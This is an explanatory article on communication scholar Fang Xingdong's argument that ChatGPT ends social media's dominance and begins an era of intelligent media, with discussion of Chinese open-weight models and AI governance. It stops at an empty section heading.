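# Fang Xingdong on ChatGPT as a communication revolution and the rise of intelligent media

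## Who is Fang Xingdong, and what did he write about ChatGPT in 2023?

Fang Xingdong (方兴东, born 1969) is a Chinese internet entrepreneur who became a professor of communication at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. In 2002 he founded Blogchina, one of the country's first blog sites. In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he and two co-authors published an article arguing that it had set off a revolution in communication. They argued that social media were losing their dominance (主导权), meaning their position as the main influence on how a society produces and spreads information, and that intelligent media (智能媒体) would succeed them. In 2024, Fang and his regular co-author Zhong Xiangming defined intelligent media as media that produce and distribute content by algorithm, using large-scale, real-time data.

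### From blogging to a professorship

Fang first made his name as a critic of Microsoft. In the late 1990s he made a poor living writing online commentaries against the dominance of the big software companies, and in 1999 he published a book urging readers to resist Microsoft's hegemony. China Daily's *China's leading blogger has NASDAQ ambitions* (2005) describes him as one of the country's first bloggers in those years, before Chinese had a word for "blog". The newspaper also credits him with coining that word, *boke* (博客), which he chose because it sounds like the English.

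Fang launched Blogchina in August 2002, according to Zixue Tai's *The Rise of the Chinese Blogosphere* (2010), and ran it with a co-founder, Wang Junxiu. It was China's first blog site only on a loose definition, though the press often called it that. Blogchina at first carried columns and did not host other people's blogs, whereas a competitor, BlogCN, opened a free hosting service in November 2002. Other pioneers included Isaac Mao, whom DW's *Hope in dialogue* (2009) introduces as the founder of the first Chinese bloggers' conference.

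Mao was also one of Fang's sharpest opponents. He started a campaign under the slogan "I am not boke", arguing that Blogchina had misunderstood what a blog was. The campaigners proposed replacing *boke* with the literal *wangzhi*, "web log", but *boke* remained the usual term. Global Voices' *Chinese Blogger's criticism over Bokee.com* (2005) collects this complaint and several others, including that Blogchina copied articles from other sites and sometimes opened a column in a writer's name without the writer's knowledge. Blogchina also drew an enormous audience by reposting the sexual diaries of a blogger called Muzimei. The article still calls the company the key figure in promoting blogs in China.

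By 2005 the site was a small business with large plans. Softbank and the games company Shanda had invested US$500,000 the year before, and six investment firms were about to add US$10 million, as the South China Morning Post's *Blog founder seeks success writ large* reported. Fang renamed the site Bokee in July 2005 and said he would list it on the Nasdaq by the end of 2006. China then had about 100 million internet users, five million of whom blogged. Two million people had Bokee accounts, but only some 400,000 posted at least once a month. Its 2004 revenue was 2 million yuan, or about US$250,000, while Sina, one of the two web portals Fang meant to overtake in influence and visitors, had taken in US$200 million. He forecast 20 million bloggers on Bokee by the end of 2005, a tenfold increase in five months. In December he was still predicting an even brighter future for Chinese blogging,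 as China Daily (2005) reported.

Bokee never reached the Nasdaq, though by Tai's account it still reported 1.2 million logins a day in late 2008. Fang had been right that ordinary Chinese would publish online in vast numbers, but wrong about how soon this would make money and who would profit, since the audience moved to other companies' social media platforms. This record is relevant when reading his later announcement of a new media era.

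Fang was also becoming a scholar during this period. He took his first two degrees at Xi'an Jiaotong University, completed a doctorate at Tsinghua University in 2006, and now teaches in Zhejiang University's School of Media and International Culture. His best-known academic paper is about how information spreads on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social platform, and how to govern it. He also started the Oral History of the Internet, a project to interview the people who built the internet. In 2021 his university's media college showed interviews of this kind, covering the spread of the internet from the 1960s to the 2020s, at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy. Fang supports cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state should govern the internet within its own borders.

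### Mass, network and social communication

Fang thinks about media in stages. He places intelligent communication (智能传播), the way information circulates through intelligent media, after mass, network and social communication. He uses these terms throughout his work.

In mass communication, a few institutions, such as newspapers and broadcasters, distribute information to a large audience. People in the audience can choose whether to read or watch, but they have almost no way to publish anything themselves. Whoever controls the newsroom therefore controls most of what the public learns.

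Fang calls the next stage, communication over the internet, "network communication". News coverage of a flood in June 2005 illustrates the change. The flood killed more than a hundred pupils at a primary school in Shalan, a town in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang. According to Hu Yong (2005), in *博客在中國* ("Blogs in China"), state television first kept silent and then played the disaster down. Reporters from the newspaper *Southern Weekend* went to the town, but the authorities suppressed their reports. The reports soon appeared on blogs, together with a reporter's notes on what he had held back to protect his paper. Before blogging, the authorities could have stopped the story with an order to editors.

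Hu concluded from cases like this one that blogs were spreading the power to speak among ordinary citizens. Until then, he wrote, the language of the state and of elites had dominated public discussion. Anyone could now publish, but the state could put pressure on the companies that hosted blogs. His article reports that in March 2004 the authorities briefly shut three blog hosts over their content, and that Chinese hosting companies then installed filtering software and employed staff to delete posts.

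In social communication, content circulates through users' connections on social media platforms. Blog readers had to visit the blog, whereas a post on Weibo, which opened in 2009, or WeChat, which followed in 2011, reaches readers because someone they know or follow has passed it on. Blogs sit on the border between network and social communication, since they had links, comments and something of a community. A new stage doesn't abolish the one before it, and newspapers and television continued throughout. On Fang's account, dominance passes from one kind of media to another.

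### ChatGPT's release and its first reception in China

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on huge quantities of text to predict how a passage continues, which OpenAI had trained further to respond helpfully to requests. ChatGPT could hold a conversation, remember what the user had said earlier in it, and write essays, plans and computer code. In *超越 ChatGPT* ("Beyond ChatGPT"), Chen Yongwei (2023) classes it as generative AI, which produces text, images or video on request, as distinct from the older "analytical" kind. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days and a hundred million in less than two months. In *ChatGPT打响大模型热潮第一枪!人工智能大模型火爆全年的背后*, their review of the year for the newspaper *Global Times*, Zhao Juecheng and Liu Caiyu (2023) noted that OpenAI had held no launch event and done almost no publicity. They called ChatGPT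 the fastest-growing consumer application in history and mentioned its tendency to talk nonsense.

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, though some users found ways around the restriction. Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*, a newsletter survey from February 2023, cites a *Nikkei Asia* report that regulators had told Tencent, Alibaba and other large technology companies not to provide access. ChatGPT still became a national topic of discussion.

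Journalists worried about their jobs. 传媒茶话会's *部分人被淘汰不可避免!但ChatGPT真能颠覆新闻业吗?* (2023) ("Can ChatGPT really overturn the news business?"), a trade discussion held on 8 February, quotes a reporter who had survived the news-writing robots of a few years earlier and now faced ChatGPT. Those who had tried the program were often calmer, and one said that using it had made her less anxious. Wen Qiao of the *National Business Daily* found that it could write a news brief or summarise a long article, which are useful tasks but only a part of journalism.

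Government officials spoke favourably of ChatGPT. At a press conference on 24 February, Chen Jiachang, a director-general at the Ministry of Science and Technology, said that large language models already had some features of general AI and that ChatGPT had vast potential uses. His minister, Wang Zhigang, added that China would apply ethical rules to AI as it did to any new technology. Wu Hequan, a former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, was less enthusiastic. He said that few companies could afford the computing power, and that Chinese firms would do better to bring AI into manufacturing, energy and other industries than to follow foreign companies in developing chatbots.

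Baidu, which owns China's leading search engine, had already decided to follow. Its chief executive, Robin Li, told investors that its chatbot, Ernie Bot, would open to the public in March and be built into Baidu Search. He expected that such features might become a new entry point for internet users. Li's hope was commercial, but it relates to the matter that interested Fang. If people go to a chatbot first when they want to know something, whoever runs it has a great deal of influence over what they find.

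Professors of communication quickly joined in, and they disagreed about how much had changed. Yu Guoming of Beijing Normal University called ChatGPT a breakthrough and predicted that AI would be involved in every kind of future media product. Hu Yong, who had written on the blogs in 2005 and was now a professor at Peking University, saw it as an assistant for writers. He said people would still do the heavy work of building a narrative and checking facts, and that it was better to ask how the program could improve human writing than how it could replace it.

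In a paper for a Chinese journalism journal, Zhou Ting and Pu Cheng of the Communication University of China warned that states could use ChatGPT as a weapon in "cognitive warfare", and that its reliance on English-language text from Europe and America would reinforce Western values. They cited an exchange, popular on Chinese social media, in which ChatGPT answered that the United States had the right to shoot down a Chinese civilian balloon but that China had no right to shoot down an American one. Pekingnology's editor asked ChatGPT the same questions and could not reproduce the answers. A chatbot may well answer the same question differently on different days, so his result does not prove the exchange was faked, but it does make a single screenshot poor evidence of a built-in double standard. When Chinese scholars were writing about ChatGPT that spring, few readers could easily check such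 claims for themselves.

Zhang Hongzhong (2025) recalled in *大模型发展背景下的信息传播结构变迁与传播学科思考*, an essay on how large models change the structure of communication, that pioneers in the media industry and in universities had seen the potential of these models by early 2023, while the wider public still had a limited grasp of them. Zhang thought the release of ChatGPT might matter no less than the birth of the internet. Fang was one of these pioneers, and the scale of his claim was not unusual among them.

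### The articles

Fang's central text on the subject is "ChatGPT的传播革命是如何发生的?——解析社交媒体主导权的终结与智能媒体的崛起" ("How did ChatGPT's communication revolution happen? The end of social media's dominance and the rise of intelligent media"). He wrote it with Gu Yeye and Zhong Xiangming and published it in the journal 现代出版 (*Modern Publishing*), 2023, no. 2. Its thesis, given in the subtitle, is that ChatGPT ends social media's dominance and begins a period in which intelligent media dominate.

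The same three people published a companion piece on regulation, "ChatGPT的治理挑战与对策研究——智能传播的'科林格里奇困境'与突破路径" ("ChatGPT's governance challenges and responses: the 'Collingridge dilemma' of intelligent communication and ways through it"), in 传媒观察 (*Media Observer*), 2023, no. 3, with Zhong as first author, Fang second and Gu third. They argue that ChatGPT confronts governments with the Collingridge dilemma and that there are ways out of it. The dilemma is that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects and hardest to control once they do.

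Fang and Zhong also wrote, without Gu, about whether ChatGPT is a revolution or a bubble. They answered the question with their own GGI-CHI model, which sets out the technical, economic and social factors they think should decide it.

These are conceptual essays that draw heavily on media history. Fang and his co-authors compare ChatGPT with earlier changes of medium and interpret it with existing theory, such as the diffusion of innovations, which describes how a new technology spreads from early users to the majority. They did not measure how people's habits had changed, and could hardly have done so in China in the first months of 2023, when OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there and Baidu had not yet opened its alternative to the public. Their claim that social media's dominance was ending was therefore a forecast, even though the title refers to the revolution in the past tense.

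It was also a joint forecast. Zhong co-wrote all three articles and is listed first on the one about governance, so "Fang's argument" is shorthand for the shared work of three people.

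## Why did Fang think ChatGPT would end the dominance of social media?

Fang's forecast depends on his account of media history. In that account, mass media lost their dominance to websites, and websites lost it to social platforms, so social platforms could lose it too. In early 2023, Fang and his co-authors thought intelligent media such as ChatGPT would replace them.

### The four stages

The table applies Fang's four stages to China. The order of the stages is his, but the approximate dates and the examples come from the general history of the Chinese internet.

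| Stage | Dates in China | Who produces content | What drives distribution | Who holds power | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Until the mid-1990s | Journalists and broadcasters | Print runs and broadcast schedules | Editors and the authorities above them | *People's Daily*, China Central Television |
| Network | 1994 to about 2009 | Website editors, later bloggers | Home pages, links and search | Portals and search engines | Sina, Sohu, Baidu, Blogchina |
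| Social | About 2009 to 2022 | Users of all kinds | Friends, followers and reposts | Platform companies | Weibo, WeChat |
| Intelligent | From late 2022 | AI models, alongside people | Algorithms working on data | Whoever runs the models and holds the data | OpenAI, Baidu (Ernie Bot), DeepSeek |

Blogging mainly changed how content was produced, while Weibo and WeChat mainly changed how it was distributed. ChatGPT affects both, because it writes the text and determines which information the user receives. In theory, that makes it a bigger change than either earlier one.

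Fang starts a new period with ChatGPT because he divides internet history by how information reaches people. A historian with other interests would divide it differently. *中美互联网30年* ("Thirty years of the Chinese and American internets") divides relations between the two countries' internet industries by decade, with cooperation in the 1990s, added competition in the 2000s and a turning point in the 2010s. That scheme doesn't require a new period to start with ChatGPT. Recommendation feeds are hard to place even in Fang's scheme. They have had huge audiences in China since the mid-2010s, but they fit neither the social row nor the intelligent one very well.

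### What dominance means

In Fang's sense, the dominant kind of media is popular and also shapes what other media produce. WeChat, for example, was dominant over Chinese newspapers in 2015. The papers still employed reporters and broke stories, but many of their readers found those stories on WeChat, so the papers opened accounts there and wrote headlines that people would want to forward.

Fang also treats dominance as a form of power. In *Sora与新控制危机* ("Sora and the new control crisis"), written after OpenAI presented its text-to-video model Sora, Fang, Zhong and Song (2024) examine how "dominant power in communication" works in intelligent communication. They argue that the arrival of ChatGPT and then Sora exposes society to a new round of "control crises" and "control revolutions".

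Those terms recall the American sociologist James Beniger's book *The Control Revolution* (1986). Beniger argued that railways and factories moved goods faster than anyone could coordinate them, and that businesses and governments regained control with the telegraph, modern bureaucracy and mass advertising. If media work in a similar way, a surge in machine-made content will give power to whoever can sort it. This helps to explain why Fang cares so much about which kind of media dominates, since a change would move control over public information from one set of institutions to another.

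### The steps of the argument

The argument of the 2023 article, as reconstructed from its title and from Fang's stages and definitions, has five steps. The wording is not his.

1. At any given time, one kind of media sets how a society produces and spreads most of its information.
2. Social media hold this position because their users make the content and pass it to one another through their connections.
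3. ChatGPT makes content itself, on request, and delivers it directly to the person who asked. It needs no other user to write the content or forward it.
4. People are taking up ChatGPT and similar systems so quickly that most information will soon reach them in this way.
5. Only one kind of media can be dominant at a time, so social media lose their dominance to intelligent media.

The third step contains the novelty. Suppose someone in Hangzhou wants to buy a used electric car. On social media, she might ask a WeChat group or read posts by people who own the model. The information exists because the owners wrote it, and it reaches her because she knows them or other users recommended their posts. If she asks a chatbot, she gets a single answer written for her question. She doesn't see the owners, so she can't judge whether they seem honest or ask them what happened to the battery. The company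 that built the chatbot has taken over the work her contacts used to do.

Intelligent media still depend on what people like these owners write, much of it on social platforms. Language models are trained on human writing, and chatbots that search the web also draw on recent posts. If the owners stop writing, chatbots' answers about new cars will get worse.

Intelligent media can also change how content is produced without changing how it is distributed. The same buyer might ask a chatbot to write a review of her new car and then post it on Weibo, where her followers would still spread it. If this becomes the usual pattern, ChatGPT will have changed what people post, but social media will still determine who sees it. Fang's conclusion requires distribution to change as well as production.

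The fourth step draws on the theory of the diffusion of innovations. In its standard form, set out by the American sociologist Everett Rogers in 1962, the first 16 per cent of adopters are innovators and early adopters, and the next 34 per cent are the "early majority". ChatGPT's early growth looked like the start of an unusually steep adoption curve. ChatGPT also had an advantage over a new social network, which is useless until one's friends join, because a chatbot's usefulness doesn't depend on how many other people use it.

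But the theory explains how people adopt new things, and much less about when they give up old ones. Television spread to nearly every household without emptying the cinemas at once, and people found a new use for radio in the car. ChatGPT's steep adoption curve was good evidence that many people would use it, but weaker evidence that they would depend less on WeChat.

The fifth step is true almost by definition, because two kinds of media can't both be the main influence on how information circulates, even if people use both. Fang can therefore accept that social media will keep their users and still predict that they will lose their dominance. But he can't establish that prediction by citing how many people use ChatGPT. He needs evidence that intelligent media now determine how other media work, as WeChat once did for newspapers.

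### Did the era begin before ChatGPT?

Fang and Zhong's 2024 definition makes the starting date hard to fix because it requires only algorithms that produce and distribute content using large-scale, real-time data. They consider data the core of both intelligent media and intelligent communication, and "intelligence" still a misleading metaphor. The word draws attention to whether the software can think, but an argument about media power depends more on who collects the data and who decides what the algorithm does with it.

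Toutiao and Douyin fit this definition well. ByteDance launched Toutiao, a news app, in 2012 and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, in 2016. Both record what each user opens, how long they stay and what they skip, and use this record to choose the next item. A user can get a full feed on Douyin without following anyone. Both apps were routinely distributing content by algorithm, using real-time data on an enormous scale, years before ChatGPT.

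Production is less clear-cut, since people make most of the content on these apps. But ByteDance had a program that wrote short sports reports for Toutiao during the 2016 Olympics, and creators on Douyin soon learned to make the kind of video the algorithm favoured. A strict definition of intelligent media could still require them to generate most of their content, which would exclude both apps.

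The early ChatGPT doesn't fit the definition perfectly either. It produced text by algorithm, but it had no real-time data about the world, because it couldn't search the web at its release and its training data stopped in 2021. It fit the part of the definition about production better than Toutiao did, but the part about distribution less well. One could count a conversation as real-time data, since the program responds to each thing the user types, but this stretches "large-scale" a good deal.

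Chinese researchers were also using the vocabulary of intelligent communication before ChatGPT. In August 2022, three months before its release, Zan Tingquan, Zhou Yihan and Zhou Yun submitted *智能传播系统模型及其经济学意义* ("A systematic model of intelligent communication and its economic significance"), with recommendation algorithms among its keywords. They described intelligent communication as a new channel of information that had appeared because machines could now act as communicators. They counted a machine as a communicator only if it was an autonomous system whose main function was to organise information by itself, and a recommendation feed comes much closer to that than a website does.

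The term "intelligent media" had an even longer history. The Communication University of China (CUC) has published a study of the field every year since 2019, according to CUC's *The AI Agent Era*. It produced the early editions with a research institute of the web portal Sina. Their *中国智能媒体发展报告（2020-2021）* (2021) ("Report on the development of China's intelligent media") presented 13 cases from the previous year, including *People's Daily*, the website of China Central Television, and Sina itself. In this usage, a state newspaper becomes an intelligent medium by adopting AI. Fang uses the term much more ambitiously, to mean the successors to social media.

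Fang and his co-authors leave open the possibility that intelligent media began before ChatGPT. In their article on Sora, they write that ChatGPT and Sora began the full "mainstreaming" of AI-generated content, which implies that such content already existed. On this reading, intelligent media had been growing for years, and ChatGPT marks the point at which they began to take over. The 2023 title, which refers to the "rise" of intelligent media, is compatible with that. Zhang Zhi'an and colleagues (2024) distinguish the stages more sharply, connecting the move to "intelligent communication" with generative AI and treating the earlier change brought by platforms as separate.

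However, an earlier start for intelligent media creates a different problem for Fang's argument. If Douyin was already an intelligent medium, algorithms had begun to replace social connections as the means of distributing content well before 2022. ByteDance would then deserve credit for some of the revolution that Fang attributes to ChatGPT.

Zhang Chaoyang, the head of Sohu, one of China's first web portals, leaves social media out of the sequence that led to ChatGPT. At the World Internet Conference in November 2026, he described two separate lines of development, as Hu Shujuan (2026) reported for the business news outlet Yicai in *乌镇峰会AI热度之下，搜狐CEO张朝阳谈“真人社交”*. The first is about getting information, and it runs from portals to search engines, recommendation feeds, and now large models. The second is about connecting people. On this account, ChatGPT is the successor to Baidu and Toutiao,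 and its success need not harm social media.

Zhang Chaoyang had a commercial interest when he spoke to Guangming Online, because he was promoting his company's feed, which shows users only what the people they follow have posted or forwarded. But part of what he said supports Fang's argument. He said that most Chinese social platforms are now built around consuming content, for which algorithms are the most efficient tool, and that their users consume it alone. If he is right, many platforms that people still call social no longer depend mainly on social connections.

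### How the forecast has fared

Usage figures allow a rough test of Fang's prediction, as long as different measures aren't confused. As a baseline for China, *第 50 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2022), a half-yearly survey from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), put the number of internet users at 1.05 billion in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. About 1.03 billion of them used instant messaging and 962 million watched short videos.

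By June 2025 the same centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in China, about twice as many as six months earlier. That was more than a third of the population, well into Rogers's early majority, which supports the fourth step of the argument. The growth didn't come at the expense of the older services, since the number of people watching short videos had meanwhile risen above a billion. China had also approved and registered 433 models for public use by 1 July 2025, according to Zhang Hongzhong's 2025 review of a book on intelligent media, although that figure doesn't measure how much people use them.

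The best worldwide evidence on chatbot use comes from OpenAI's own data. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues reported that about 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, were using ChatGPT each week by July 2025. They sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 per user, which is fewer than four a day. Surveys at the time found that the average internet user spent more than two hours a day on social media, so people were still spending far more time there than on ChatGPT.

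The same study partly supports Fang on what people do with ChatGPT. The share of messages seeking information rose from 14 to 24 per cent in a year. But people might once have typed these questions into a search engine, so search may be under the most pressure, which would fit Zhang Chaoyang's version of the history better than Fang's.

Fang's claim fares worst when measured by news use. In its *Digital News Report* (2025), the Reuters Institute at Oxford found that 7 per cent of the people it surveyed used chatbots for news each week, and 15 per cent of those under 25. In the United States, 54 per cent had got news from social media and video platforms in the past week, and these sources had overtaken television for the first time. More than two years after Fang and his co-authors announced the end of social media's dominance, social media were still growing as a source of news, at least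 in the United States. The survey doesn't cover mainland China and predates the most recent growth in chatbots, but its figures make it difficult to claim that the change had already happened in 2023.

The evidence better supports Fang's own concept, which concerns control of distribution. Yu Guoming had called ChatGPT a breakthrough in 2023. Two years later, he and two co-authors observed in *新闻生产平台化* ("News production becomes platform-based") that the line between older platforms and generative AI was fading, because WeChat, Weibo and Baidu had all built in the Chinese model DeepSeek. A WeChat user who once relied on friends' posts can now ask DeepSeek a question without leaving the app. Zhang Hongzhong also thinks that large models tend to re-centralise distribution, which social media had spread among many users.

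This is a victory for intelligent media if dominance belongs to a kind of media, as Fang sees it, because each question that WeChat's users ask DeepSeek shifts a little of that dominance from social connections to algorithms. Very little has shifted between companies, since Tencent still owns WeChat and decides where the search box goes. ByteDance similarly owns both Douyin and a popular chatbot, Doubao. In China, the owners of the old kind of media have been adding the new kind to their products, whereas the title of the 2023 article suggests that one kind will push out the other.

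Even Sohu, whose new feed relies on followers to distribute videos, has been doing so. Hu reports that the company uses AI models to summarise long videos and to write subtitles for physics lessons full of formulas. Sohu's feed is small and still runs on subsidies, so it is poor evidence of where most Chinese users are heading. But it is a working example of intelligent media taking over more of the production while social connections keep control of distribution, which Fang's fifth step rules out as a lasting arrangement.

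## What did Fang conclude for China and for the governance of AI?

Fang and Zhong advised Chinese AI companies in 2023 to globalise. On governance, Fang and his co-authors warned that regulators might understand ChatGPT's risks only when it was too late to control them easily, and by 2024 they were calling for a worldwide system of cooperation. The two conclusions are hard to reconcile, because Chinese companies have since reached the world largely by giving their models away, and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

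### Revolution or bubble?

Fang and Zhong used their GGI-CHI model to judge whether ChatGPT was a revolution or a bubble. They examined ChatGPT in relation to artificial general intelligence, general-purpose technology and the diffusion of innovations, and also considered open source and non-profit ownership.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. A general-purpose technology, as economists use the term, is an invention such as electricity that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. It doesn't have to be intelligent, and its effects can take a long time to appear. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1890s, but their productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned the buildings around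 the motors.

Ownership affects who controls a technology and who profits from it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and in 2019 it set up a company that capped investors' returns. Zhang Hui and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT:从技术创新到范式革命* ("ChatGPT: from technological innovation to paradigm revolution"), traced ChatGPT partly to this arrangement, along with OpenAI's mission and its flat, project-based organisation. But OpenAI kept the model behind ChatGPT closed, and it dropped the cap in 2025. There is now less reason than in 2023 to count its unusual ownership as a safeguard.

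Fang and Zhong concluded that ChatGPT showed the promise of a general-purpose technology and was about to reach the mainstream, but they left open whether it would control the industry. Their caution was sensible, since electricity changed every industry without giving any one power company control over them all.

Their framing of the technology as either a revolution or a bubble is less helpful, because a technology can be both. Investors lost large sums on internet shares in 2000, but the internet kept spreading, and Fang founded Blogchina two years later.

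### The iPhone and Sputnik comparisons

Fang and Zhong called ChatGPT an "iPhone moment" for the AI industry. Jensen Huang, who had a commercial interest in AI as head of the chip company Nvidia, used the same phrase, as the Fudan University philosopher Wang Jinlin (2023) noted in *诸神之战* ("War of the gods"). Wang contrasted Huang's praise with the views of the linguist Noam Chomsky, who thought such models could describe and predict but not explain, and of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considered chatbots very interesting tools at most. Neither objection weakens the comparison much, because the first iPhone changed its industry without being intelligent. Rival manufacturers soon gave up their keyboards, and software developers started writing for touchscreens.

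The later history of smartphones is also relevant to the question Fang and Zhong left open. Apple never controlled the whole industry, because Google offered phone makers its Android system for free, and most smartphones now run it. Apple's share of the profits is still far larger than its share of the phones.

They also compared ChatGPT to a "satellite moment", a reference to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The United States, which had assumed it was ahead, responded by founding NASA and spending heavily on science education. In Fang and Zhong's comparison, it was China that was shocked, by an American company. They thought the moment might reverse China's position, which can be read pessimistically or optimistically. ChatGPT could show that Chinese companies, which had seemed close to the front in AI, had fallen behind, or it could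 spur them to catch up, as Sputnik spurred the Americans. Zhang Hui and colleagues stressed the danger and described ChatGPT as an important part of the "bottleneck" technologies, the Chinese term for technologies that other countries can withhold from China.

Fang's advice to globalise was not an obvious conclusion in early 2023. ChatGPT was not available in mainland China, so Baidu and its competitors had the home market largely to themselves, and the engineer Wu Hequan saw little reason for Chinese firms to chase foreign chatbots. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted that censorship would keep Chinese models well below ChatGPT's level, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*.

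### DeepSeek and the export of open models

Xu's prediction failed in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a company in Fang's city of Hangzhou, released its model R1. R1 performed about as well as the leading American models of the time. DeepSeek published its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone could download the model and run it on their own computers. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded AI app in the world. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025) in Singapore noted that many saw this as undermining American attempts to contain China's progress in AI.

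Western commentators now began to call DeepSeek's success a Sputnik moment for the United States. Newsgd, a news site in Guangdong, rejected the label in *Deepseek is not a Sputnik moment, but seeking deep of AI*. Two years earlier, Fang and Zhong had made the same comparison about an American success that alarmed China.

Chinese companies have since expanded abroad mainly through open-weight models like R1. *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026), by Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main site for sharing such models, traces much of the progress of 2025 to R1's release. Jia Jiye (2026) reported for *China Youth Daily* in *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* ("A conversation in Wuzhen on the future of open-source AI") that by November 2026 Alibaba had released more than 470 models in its Qwen series, and developers had downloaded them over four billion times. Chinese models accounted for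 41 per cent of all downloads of open models, more than American ones, according to CCTV's *开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (2026) ("Open source and sharing power innovation"). CCTV is a state broadcaster with an interest in promoting China's success, but it took the figure from the largest platform for open models.

These numbers are better evidence that the advice to globalise was sound than that following it is profitable. A download brings in no money by itself, and one developer may download the same model many times. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) found that Chinese companies were trying various ways to earn money from open models and that it was uncertain whether these would last. They also judged that government support had played a substantial part and might not continue. Moonshot AI faced a shortage of computing capacity after it released Kimi K3, then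 the largest open model in the world, in July 2026. Within 48 hours demand had nearly exhausted its computers, and it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. Publishing the weights helps with such a shortage because foreign users can then run the model on their own machines, but they can also do so without paying Moonshot.

### What Fang made of DeepSeek

Fang wrote several articles about DeepSeek in 2025, including "The DeepSeek Moment", with Wang Ben and Zhong, and another that warned of a "trap" in the popular narrative about the company. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) draw on both in *Research on the Evolutionary Dynamics of the Global AI Divide*, the report of a working group that Fang chaired. They value DeepSeek less for its performance or commercial success than for challenging the belief that only companies with enormous capital can build advanced AI.

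The report's larger subject is the "AI divide" between countries that build and own AI and countries that can only rent it or supply cheap labour for it. Fang and his colleagues argue that an "impossible trinity" of technology, capital and politics keeps the divide open. In economics, the phrase means three aims of which a government can achieve only two, but they use it more loosely, for three forces that reinforce one another. Advanced models are expensive, so a few rich companies own them, and governments protect those companies and restrict exports of the chips that others need.

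DeepSeek is supposed to break this circle by making models cheap and open. The report cites estimates that computing cost US$78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and US$191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model at less than US$6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Part of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few for each piece of text. Fang and his colleagues want international organisations to help supply such models as "intelligent public goods", so that a health service in a poor country, for example, could adapt one to its own language and stop paying a foreign company for each request.

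Their account makes DeepSeek look more like a grassroots project than it was. They call its approach "bottom-up", but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company with profits from his hedge fund, which had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before American export controls took effect. They also criticise closed developers for withholding training data, which DeepSeek hasn't published either. And open models don't necessarily stay cheap to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), and few organisations in poor countries have the hardware to run it. Their hopes for DeepSeek are less realistic than the report's observation that many countries lack the organisations to turn a model into a service.

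In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a professor of international studies at Renmin University, recommended much the same policy as Fang for very different reasons. He wanted China to offer developing countries affordable open-source AI with a "land-grabbing" mentality, using subsidies and diplomatic pressure and accepting losses where necessary. An African ministry that received a free Chinese model might not be able to tell which motive was behind it. Its ability to switch to another model later would matter more, and open weights make switching easier than a contract with a single supplier does.

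Fang's view is also close to official policy. His group published its report through a programme of the World Internet Conference, which the Chinese government founded, and CCTV reported that Xi Jinping put openness first in his July 2026 proposals for global AI governance. That is a reason to look for drawbacks that the report might underrate, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The Collingridge dilemma

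The governance article that Zhong, Fang and Gu published in 2023 takes its dilemma from the British scholar David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The 2026 report cites their article when explaining why AI is much harder to control late, because by then the technology, the market and the companies' interests have become entrenched.

This could happen with ChatGPT in schools. In March 2023 a regulator could only guess whether pupils who used it would stop learning to write. Several years of exam results might answer that question, but by then teachers would have redesigned their courses around chatbots and publishers would have built them into textbooks. ChatGPT's rapid growth also left regulators unusually little time to respond.

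Collingridge himself advised preferring technologies whose mistakes a society can discover and correct easily. Open models reduce dependence on any one company, and outside researchers can inspect them for faults, but their mistakes are harder to correct. Liu Dayiheng, who leads the development of Qwen's language models, acknowledged at the 2026 World Internet Conference that a developer can't withdraw an open model or repair every copy, as it could with a model on its own servers. Jia also reports Liu's warning that people who hold the weights can find ways around a model's safeguards.

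Fang and his colleagues propose to manage this with basic safety tests, checks for bias, labels on data sources and ways of tracing responsibility. Such tests can detect only what a model can do at the time. Liu made this point against a proposal to restrict access to the most capable models and leave weaker ones open. He thought developers might be underestimating today's models, because better training methods could bring out further abilities years after release. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, since developers can't recall an open model once they have released it. Gao Xi, a DeepSeek engineer on the same panel, replied that closed models carry risks too, which is true, although their owners can switch them off.

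### Four grades of risk

Fang, Zhong and Song's 2024 article on Sora sorts the risks of AI-generated content by cause and mechanism into four grades of "dysfunction". From lowest to highest, these are behavioural, functional, structural and *dianfuxing* (颠覆性). The last word normally means "disruptive" or "subversive", but the article's English abstract translates it as "extinction-level". These are different dangers, because a technology can overturn a political order without killing anyone.

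The three authors see the central risk more in people than in the software. They argue that digital technology has connected the world closely while people's basic ability to cooperate and govern themselves has broken down. They therefore give first priority to a new and efficient system of global cooperation. Such a system is harder to build than to endorse, especially while the leading AI powers treat the technology as a contest.

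The 2026 report is more specific. It recommends a scientific and governance advisory body under the United Nations in which developing countries have a substantial voice, and shared data and models in neglected languages. It also recommends compulsory human rights assessments and human review wherever AI influences policing, welfare, hiring, credit or medical triage, with a right of appeal for the people affected.

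### China's interim measures

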